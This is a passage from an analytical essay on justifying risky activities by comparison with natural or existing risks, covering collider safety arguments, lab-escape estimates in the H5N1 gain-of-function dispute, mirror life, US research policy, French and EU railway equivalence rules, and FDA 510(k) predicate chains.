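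A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be, and leave it to those who want to run the experiment to justify a low value. The expected number of deaths depends heavily on this value. If the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, expected deaths are 650 when P(X|not A) is one in a thousand, but fewer than one when it is one in a million.

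One reason to choose a low value for colliders is that a mistake in a safety argument does not make dangerous particles exist. If Giddings and Mangano had miscalculated how white dwarfs stop black holes, the LHC would still be harmless unless it could make black holes that neither evaporated nor kept their charge. However, the reasons for doubting that it could make them rest on the same theories as the safety report, so a serious mistake in those theories could undermine both. The formula shows that refining P(X|A) from one in a billion to one in a trillion would achieve almost nothing, though it does not show that the LHC was dangerous.

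The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues imagine a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take reported probabilities at face value. The estimate in their example would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported 10⁻⁹. They also don't claim that very small probabilities are always unjustified. The tiny odds of winning a lottery, for example, follow from a short calculation about a familiar process.

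### Independent arguments

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the error term. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other no more likely, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This is why Ord and colleagues admired the layered black-hole analysis.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. If the two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, however carefully researchers check the rest. Kent warned of this problem in the case for RHIC's safety, because both the theoretical case against strangelets and the astronomical limits relied on theory, so an error in the theory might damage both. The black-hole arguments from evaporation and charge overlap in the same way, so the argument from stars adds more protection than either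 of them adds to the other.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the activity is dangerous while another assesses the risk objectively. They also suggest testing a method on smaller, more common accidents if it predicts any. This test isn't possible for a collider that would either destroy the whole planet or do no damage.

### How small must the risk be?

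None of this settles what probability of global catastrophe would be acceptable, a question Kent found hardly anyone had seriously examined. One early answer came from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, but that calculations put it slightly lower.

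The figure of three in a million does not appear in the published analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested decades later that Compton had made it up, and called it "far, far too large". But Compton seems to have been willing to defend a risk of that size in public. For a population of six billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 18,000 expected deaths.

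Kent applied the same test to RHIC. Dar and colleagues had put the risk over the collider's ten-year life at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸. An individual might reasonably ignore a risk that small, which is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But across six billion people, it allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who calculated the limit, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

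If we refuse to call even one expected death negligible, the risk must be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Kent derived a stricter standard from British policy on radioactive waste, which required the yearly risk of certain accidents to stay below one in a million. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. If we take five deaths as typical, the equivalent limit on the risk of killing six billion people is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

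Counting future generations makes the limit stricter still. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, its destruction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Kent roughly estimated that counting these equally with present lives would lower the limit to 10⁻²² a year, and acknowledged that this step was controversial.

Tegmark and Bostrom described their limit of 10⁻¹² a year as "reassuringly small". For a population of six billion, that limit equals 0.006 expected deaths a year, which meets the standard of one expected death. But it is a thousand times too high for the standard based on radioactive waste, and ten billion times too high if future lives count equally.

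The strictest of these standards may be impossible to meet by argument alone. If a safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it is wrong must be below 10⁻¹¹ a year to meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Critics told Kent that such demands would stop many useful activities. Kent replied that nobody had yet shown this with specific examples, and that more theoretical work and a gradual start could have reduced the uncertainty at RHIC. Kent accepted that benefits might justify a risk that is not negligible, but said that defenders of the experiment should then argue openly on that basis.

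Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the result to join the debate. The first version of the RHIC review instead described a risk limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never went back to the government to ask for approval again on the basis of the revised report.

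## Natural pandemics as the comparison for pathogen research

As far as we know, natural particle collisions have harmed nobody, but natural pandemics have killed many millions of people. Defenders of risky pathogen research therefore make a different comparison with nature. They argue that new pathogens keep arising in animals and spreading to people, so an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible or more deadly adds little to the danger, and may even reduce it if the experiment helps us prepare.

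### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. A group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reached the same general result by a different method. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains, both groups wanted to find genetic signs that a bird virus was becoming able to spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them.

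A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that journals not publish the results, because it feared that someone might use the details to make a weapon. Early in 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months. Journals published both papers that year. People now call this kind of work *gain-of-function* research, because it gives a pathogen new abilities. The term also covers a lot of harmless biology, so critics prefer the term *potential pandemic pathogens*, meaning microbes that would probably be both deadly and contagious in people and are not already circulating.

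In January 2015, Fouchier argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, so the chance that the next one would come from nature was "orders of magnitude larger" than the chance that it would come from a laboratory. He also expected the research to help predict and prevent pandemics. Kawaoka had argued that the ferret studies showed that H5N1 was a real pandemic threat, and so gave governments a reason to keep replacing expired stocks of H5N1 vaccine.

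If Fouchier is right about both the risk and the benefit, stopping the work would lead to more deaths. But natural pandemics cannot support the no-harm form of the argument. Fouchier needs the small-addition form, which requires the rates of natural pandemics and of pandemics that start in laboratories, and an estimate of how many people each kind would kill.

### How often natural pandemics happen

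In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective drugs cut short many later epidemics. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per thousand people in the world. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7, and COVID-19 had an intensity of 0.33 in its first 72 weeks.

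Marani and colleagues then used the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 to estimate today's rates. An epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 880 years, a 0.11% chance each year. One at least as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 129 years, a 0.8% chance each year. These estimates are uncertain. An earlier version of the abstract gave 400 years for an epidemic like that of 1918, and a correction more than doubled that figure. The rate at which epidemics begin has also varied ninefold over the centuries. If it tripled, which Marani and colleagues think could happen within decades, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur about every 290 years.

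Fouchier's figure of one pandemic every 30 years counts influenza pandemics of every size. The 2009 pandemic caused roughly 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from respiratory illness, compared with tens of millions of deaths in 1918. People who worry about an engineered H5N1 virus have in mind a pandemic at least as bad as 1918, and the natural rate of pandemics that severe is about one-thirtieth of Fouchier's rate.

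The natural rate of pandemics worse than 1918 is mostly guesswork. Marani and colleagues fitted a curve in which an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer, and Cirillo and Taleb got a similar result from a longer record. However, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that curves with thinner tails could fit equally well.

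We can still make a rough estimate of the natural death toll. Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics over some 2,450 years. At the corrected average of 7 million deaths each, that comes to about 200,000 deaths a year. Today's figure could be several times higher, because the world had far fewer people for most of that period and historians have surely missed some epidemics, though modern medicine lowers it.

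### The 1977 influenza strain

Fouchier also used the no-harm form, with past laboratory work as the baseline instead of natural pandemics. "Scientific research has never triggered a virus pandemic," he told a news service in 2014. In his 2015 letter, he added that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release, including in the years when laboratories had almost no containment. But there is probably a counterexample.

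In 1977, H1N1 influenza reappeared after about 20 years and spread around the world. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, but this one was nearly the same as strains from the 1950s, as would be expected if it had been stored frozen. Lipsitch and Galvani, in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, call a laboratory accident the most likely explanation. They cite an article that Kawaoka himself co-wrote, and note that the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who supports the research, agrees.

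Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977. Researchers at the time worked with little containment and tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people, so we can't conclude that the virus escaped from a laboratory like his. This is a fair reason to doubt that the accident is comparable to a modern one, but it doesn't defend the claim that research has never triggered a pandemic, because a virus that escaped through a badly run vaccine trial would still have come from research.

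If we count 1977, research caused one of the five influenza pandemics since 1918. One uncertain event is a poor basis for a rate, but with it on record, it is hard to be confident that natural pandemics are orders of magnitude more common than research-caused ones. The 1977 outbreak was fairly mild, partly because many older people were immune from earlier exposure to the virus, whereas nobody would have that protection against a new H5N1 strain.

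The clean record of more recent experiments adds little. Fouchier says that no one caught a virus in a decade of transmission studies. If ten laboratories had done such work for ten years, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% per laboratory per year. The critics' basic estimate is only 0.2%, so such a record could not contradict it. The record may also be incomplete, because many laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for infection. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* tested some workers who had handled the type of virus behind the 1957 pandemic and found no infections, but the group was small, and the paper described the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown.

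### Estimates of the laboratory rate

The main estimates all start from the same American record. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous pathogens reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels. These laboratories operated for 2,044 laboratory-years in total, which gives a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate at level 3 must be somewhat higher, because the total includes laboratories at levels 2 and 4.

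In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Estimates of that chance had ranged from 10% to 20% in a simulation and from 5% to 60% in simpler models. They calculated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. At the top of that range, a single laboratory would be about as likely as nature to start a pandemic on the scale of 1918.

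To estimate the number of deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The lowest figures imply about 17 million deaths (the article prints 2 million, apparently by mistake, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeats that figure). The highest imply about 1.6 billion, which the article gives as 1.4 billion. They multiplied their totals by the chance of a pandemic and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

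Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, considered ten laboratories working for ten years. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. They put the chance that an escape would lead to a pandemic at 1% to 30%, so the ten laboratories together would have about a 0.2% to 5% chance of causing one over the ten years.

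Their worst-case estimate is 27%, based on a much higher escape rate from an official assessment of an animal-disease laboratory planned in Kansas. The assessment estimated a chance of about 70% that an escape would cause infection during the building's 50-year life. The government later cut this estimate more than 600-fold, to 0.11%. Reviewers from the National Research Council said the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Because official estimates for one building can differ this much, nobody should rely heavily on any single number.

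Fouchier used the same record as the critics and concluded that an infection that spread to someone else would occur at his laboratory less than once every 33 billion years.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 40 million

Fouchier's upper figure is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year, roughly 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Seven adjustments, multiplied together, account for the whole difference.

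| Fouchier's reason for a lower estimate | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections was viral, and only ten people use his laboratory | 14 times |
| Staff are well trained, work in pairs with animals and handle the virus in sealed cabinets | 10 times |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 times |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 times |
| An infected worker would give off less virus | 100 times |
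| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 times |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times |

Several of these are reasonable. Fouchier's laboratory is probably safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves said that better containment and vaccination might make their estimate too high. But Fouchier conceded that nobody had measured how much the cabinets and training help, and assumed a factor of at least 10. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called both this factor and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

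They also objected to the infection rate Fouchier started from. By the rule of three, a record with no viral infections is consistent with a rate up to three times as high as the one he used. Many workers in the American record were already vaccinated against the pathogens they handled, so lowering the rate again for vaccination counts its benefit twice. Records from the laboratories of one American research institute, which counted the hours people actually worked at level 3, gave a much higher rate of about one infection per hundred years of full-time work.

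The most serious problem is that the adjustments are not independent, because drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated an escape in the Netherlands and found a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect it. If one exposure in twenty goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 20, however well they work in the other nineteen cases, but Fouchier assumed a factor of at least 500.

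The accident may also happen outside the original laboratory. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three incidents, involving anthrax, Ebola and H5N1, in which staff had sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and staff vaccination at the original laboratory do not protect people at the laboratory that receives the material.

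Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety arguments applies here too. Suppose Fouchier's calculation has a 99% chance of being right, and the risk if it is wrong is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby gave. The overall risk is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, that means 17 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which is far fewer than 2,000 but not negligible.

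The critics' estimate also has weaknesses. It is based on infections with other pathogens, none of which spread further, and assumes that influenza would escape at the same rate. Its upper end combines the most contagious virus with the most deadly one. The real risk at a well-run laboratory is probably lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and far higher than Fouchier's estimate. But other laboratories may repeat published experiments with less care, and an estimate for Rotterdam is a poor guide to their risk.

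### Comparing the two rates

In an assessment for the US government, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The natural rate for an epidemic like the one in 1918 is 0.11% a year. Research could therefore increase the risk by about a seventh, or make it eight times as high.

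The expected deaths are just as uncertain. If ten laboratories did this work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate would mean 20,000 expected deaths a year, about a tenth of the rough natural toll of 200,000. Their highest estimate for one laboratory is seven times the natural toll. At Fouchier's rate, even the risk of a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only about 0.04 expected deaths a year. So the small-addition form might succeed, but that depends almost entirely on the estimate of laboratory risk, which people disagree about.

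Twenty thousand expected deaths a year would be a terrible harm for a research programme to cause, even if natural pandemics killed ten times as many people.

### Are laboratory viruses like natural ones?

The comparison also assumes that the viruses are similar. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, every mutation in Fouchier's virus had already been found in natural bird flu, but not all in the same strain. A defender can take this as a sign that the virus was already close to arising naturally, while a critic can answer that the danger comes from the combination. The equivalent fraction f is close to one if we compare single mutations but, as far as anyone has observed, zero if we compare whole viruses.

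I think the critic has the stronger argument, since people catch whole viruses. But the closeness still matters because it raises the chance that such a virus will also arise naturally, though nobody knows by how much. Natural selection in birds favours viruses that spread well between birds, and mutations that help a virus spread between mammals may bring no advantage there. An experimenter who selects for spread between mammals can produce combinations of mutations that would rarely arise in nature. In 2014 Kawaoka's group built a virus resembling the 1918 strain from genes found in separate natural viruses, and concluded that a similar one could emerge naturally. Lipsitch and Galvani called the logic "elusive".

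Where an outbreak starts also affects how much harm it does. Many laboratories are in or near cities, and an infected worker may take the train home before feeling ill. Klotz and Sylvester included commuting in their estimates, and wanted this work to move to remote places where staff would quarantine before leaving. But laboratory staff know which virus they are handling and may have a vaccine and drugs ready, while a natural outbreak can spread for weeks before anyone identifies it.

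Fouchier's strongest argument about similarity is that laboratory viruses may be less fit. His ferret virus spread less efficiently between ferrets than seasonal influenza does, and none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. Viruses that adapt to one host often become weaker in another. Scientists used this effect to make the vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella.

But there were only six of those ferrets, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that with so few animals, the true death rate could be as high as 46%. Another bird-flu virus had become transmissible between ferrets without becoming any less deadly. Researchers can't know before an experiment whether the virus it produces will be weaker, so a reviewer deciding whether to allow the experiment can't assume it will be.

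### Would the research prevent natural pandemics?

If laboratory viruses are poor guides to human disease, the research is safer but also less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby imagine that a quarter of ferret-adapted viruses would be dangerous to people and the rest would be weakened. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high. But when health agencies responded to a natural virus with the same mutations, it would be harmless three times out of four.

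CDC scientists said the research was already helping. They had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations from the ferret studies in H5N1 viruses there. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody could tell whether those viruses were more dangerous than average. A mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes, and the 2009 pandemic virus lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign. At the time of the dispute, nobody had identified a pandemic influenza virus before its pandemic began.

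If natural pandemics kill 200,000 people a year on average, research that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 2,000 lives a year, enough to offset the expected deaths from one laboratory at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Even preventing all 200,000 deaths would not offset the expected deaths at the top of the range.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that the research is being compared with the wrong baseline. The money and time could go to other work, such as better vaccines, faster vaccine production or studies of viruses that already infect people, most of which carries little or no risk of a pandemic. The question is how many more lives the dangerous experiments would save than the same spending elsewhere, and comparing them with natural pandemics does not help answer it. Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that safer methods may not answer the same scientific questions. That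 is true, but the argument for taking the risk was that the experiments would save lives.

### The worst pandemics and mirror life

The comparison with natural pandemics gets weaker as the disaster gets larger. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. Their median estimates of the chance that a pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100 were 5% for a natural pandemic and 10% for an engineered one. For human extinction, the estimates were 0.05% and 2%, so the ratio of engineered to natural risk rose from 2 to 40. These are guesses by people who had chosen to attend such a conference, and the estimates for engineered pandemics include deliberate attacks. Still, humanity's long survival gives some reason to expect this pattern, because it is reassuring about natural diseases but not about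 diseases that nature has never produced.

*Mirror life* is the extreme case. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror microbe, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it, because much of their machinery works by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In theory, it could threaten people, animals and plants together.

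There has been no known natural outbreak of mirror microbes. The no-harm form therefore fails because there are no past events to count, and the small-addition form fails because the natural rate is zero, so any risk from mirror life is entirely new. Ordinary bacteria are the wrong baseline because they lack the mirror-image molecules that cause the worry.

This does not prove that mirror life would be dangerous, since such a microbe might find very little it could digest and die out quickly. But that argument is based on biochemistry, and someone would have to show that it holds in soil, in the sea and inside a human body. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on American policy, says that scientists disagree about whether to ban the work at this stage and no government had yet passed a law against it.

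### US policy from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 existing projects may have fitted this description. Researchers could still study natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The rule therefore treated nature as a baseline that experiments should not exceed without review, rather than as a reason to let them exceed it.

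The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals case by case. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The second test is close to the one Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for. A broader policy followed in 2024.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". Huxiu reports that 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Comparing most of that work with pandemic influenza makes little sense.

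The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Creating a mirror organism counts as making a pathogen more harmful. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

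The 1977 strain exposed a weakness in the comparison with natural pandemics. A virus that circulated in the 1950s is natural, but it is not part of today's baseline once it has disappeared and people born since then have no immunity to it. The ban on recreating extinct pathogens addresses this weakness.

Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still be funded if an independent body reviews it and recommends funding. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is sensible for ordinary harms and spares much routine biology from review, but it is harder to defend for unlikely catastrophes. An experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a virus that could kill 17 million people might not need review, depending on what experts consider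 trivial.

The policy's wording has worried people on both sides. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that in practice it could be either too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research". This reverses the small-addition argument by treating the ban as the risky activity and the deaths from natural outbreaks that research might have prevented as its harm. It needs the same evidence about benefits that defenders of the H5N1 experiments struggled to provide.

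The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions 180 days to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. Research at institutions that take no federal money is also exempt, although the government "strongly encouraged" them to adopt equivalent checks and warned that not doing so could affect their chances of future funding. A full ban on privately funded experiments would need a new law.

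## Comparison rules in medical devices, railways and planetary protection

In some industries, the law lets a company justify opening a tram line or selling an artificial hip by showing that the line or hip is as safe as something already in use. These rules apply the equal-treatment form of the argument from comparison, and their history shows how well the comparison works in practice. Planetary scientists have proposed a similar rule for microbes that travel between worlds.

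### Railways

French transport engineers follow a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already running. French law now calls the principle GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state agency that oversees tram and metro safety, explains how to apply it. STRMTG traces the legal duty for urban systems to a decree of May 2003.

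The word "overall" lets designers offset a weakness in one part of a system with a strength in another, but STRMTG limits these trade-offs. A lower risk of individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot offset a higher risk of collective ones, such as derailments and fires. A metro where fewer people fall from platforms would still need fire protection as good as that of existing metros. This limit keeps frequent small gains from obscuring the risk of a rare disaster, as the lives saved from ordinary floods obscured the risk that the dam would burst.

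Designers also cannot count any safety benefit to passengers who switch from driving to the tram. Those passengers may well be safer, but almost any tram looks safe compared with driving. STRMTG warns that counting this benefit would inevitably lower the safety of future systems.

Where recognised technical standards exist, STRMTG prefers them to comparison. If a designer uses comparison, the older system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. By the rule of three, two years without an accident exclude only accident rates above about one every eight months, so they are very weak evidence about disasters. Near misses are more common than accidents, so including them makes the record more informative.

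The other requirements must provide most of the assurance. The designer must supply the older system's safety documents, identify every difference between the two systems and check the new design against current standards. The designer must also show that the parts work safely together, as well as that each part is safe on its own.

Regulation 402/2013 (European Union, 2013) has similar rules for significant changes to railways. A company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a "reference system", or by estimating the risk directly. A reference system has to meet four conditions.

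- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country that is making the change.
- It has similar functions, and similar connections to other systems.
- It runs under similar operating conditions.
- It runs in a similar environment.

If all four conditions hold, the risks from the hazards the reference system covers count as acceptable. Each hazard is compared separately, so a new hazard needs its own analysis. Where the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe or add safety measures. An independent body checks the work.

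The conditions on functions, operation and environment are a practical test of whether the equivalent fraction f is close to one. The condition on approval is there because people may have tolerated the old system without good reason. Under this condition, a railway cannot justify a new signalling system by comparing it with an old one that would not be approved today.

The regulation also guards against small risks that add up. Assessors can set aside a hazard if its risk is too small to justify further safety measures, but the combined risk of all the hazards they set aside must stay below a defined share of the total risk.

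In November 2025 the French agency extended its guidance on driverless road transport from passenger services to goods vehicles. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), designers should normally compare a driverless system with another driverless system. If no comparable system exists, they can carry out a dedicated safety study. They also need a separate safety analysis for every route, because no two routes are alike. As with trams, they cannot count the safety gained when people switch from ordinary vehicles, although this gain is a popular argument for driverless transport.

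### The 510(k) route for medical devices

When the US Congress created a system for regulating medical devices in 1976, many devices were already on sale. Congress let them stay on the market and allowed manufacturers to justify new devices by comparing them with the existing ones. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports that more than 3,000 devices a year reach the American market this way.

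The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the *predicate*. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the legal test. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

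The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, many of them never tested for safety. Clearance therefore means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe than its predicate. Congress intended all high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter route that requires clinical data, but in December 2012 manufacturers could still use the 510(k) route for 19 high-risk types.

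One of those types was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. In July 2008 the FDA cleared one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades.

The chain ended at three metal hip implants from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes the researchers' finding that all three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other implants. The European railway rules would have excluded these three implants as references.

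The new hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. An implant's features act together in the body, so matching them one at a time does not show that the whole device is safe. The same problem arose with Fouchier's ferret virus, whose mutations had all occurred in nature but never in the same strain.

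By 2010, records from England and Wales showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) warns that such hips can also release chromium into the blood, with unknown effects.

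A fairly small trial could have revealed the problem. If the usual rate of repeat operations is about 3%, following about 120 patients with each kind of hip for five years gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. A large registry can be faster. In Australia's national registry of hip replacements, the high rate of repeat operations was evident after nine months.

In 2016 the FDA ended the 510(k) route for metal-on-metal total hips and required premarket approval instead.

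### How small differences add up

A long chain of comparisons can end in an unsafe device even if it starts from a safe one. Suppose a regulator accepts any device whose risk is at most 5% higher than its predicate's. After k steps, the risk can be 1.05ᵏ times the original. Ten steps allow an increase of about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and fifteen allow the risk to more than double. If 3% of patients with the first device need another operation, the rate can reach 4.9% after ten steps without anyone breaking the rule.

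American law does not grant manufacturers a 5% margin, but no practical study could verify exact equality. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 3.15%, researchers would need about 200,000 patients in each group, compared with about 1,700 for the full rise from 3% to 4.9%. The total drift is therefore much easier to detect than any single step, but detecting it requires comparing the latest device with the first.

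A regulator can limit drift by comparing every new device with the same fixed reference. It can also raise the standard as technology improves. The French rules do this by requiring a check against current standards. AI companies face similar drift when they compare each new model with the last one released.

A chain of comparisons can also reduce risk. If each device carried 5% less risk than its predicate, ten steps would cut the risk by about 40%. Whether risk rises or falls depends on the evidence at each step, and for some devices very little of it is public. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the eleven surgical meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's database had no summary for another six. The manufacturers of the remaining three reported laboratory tests but gave no details, and none of the eleven had any clinical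 data on the FDA's site.

### Devices based on recalled predicates

A manufacturer can cite a recalled device as a predicate. The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. If a company withdraws a device voluntarily, other companies can still use it as a predicate. In 2012 the head of the FDA's device centre complained that the agency had to clear devices based on such predicates.

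Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied devices authorized by comparison with recalled ones. They started with all 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for defects likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

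Because the study selected devices that had failed, that figure alone does not show that recalled predicates are dangerous. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also examined 265 newer devices that manufacturers had based on 104 of the recalled ones. Devices based on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

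Even the low end of that range is a large difference, but it does not prove that the predicates caused the later recalls. Some kinds of device may be harder to make safe, and matching may not fully account for this.

Eric Henry, an adviser to device companies, told Schmitt that the results did not alarm him. A company may recall a device because of a later change in its design, or may fix the fault and make the device safe again. These are fair reasons not to treat every recalled predicate as unsafe, but they do not explain why devices descended from recalled ones did so much worse than the controls.

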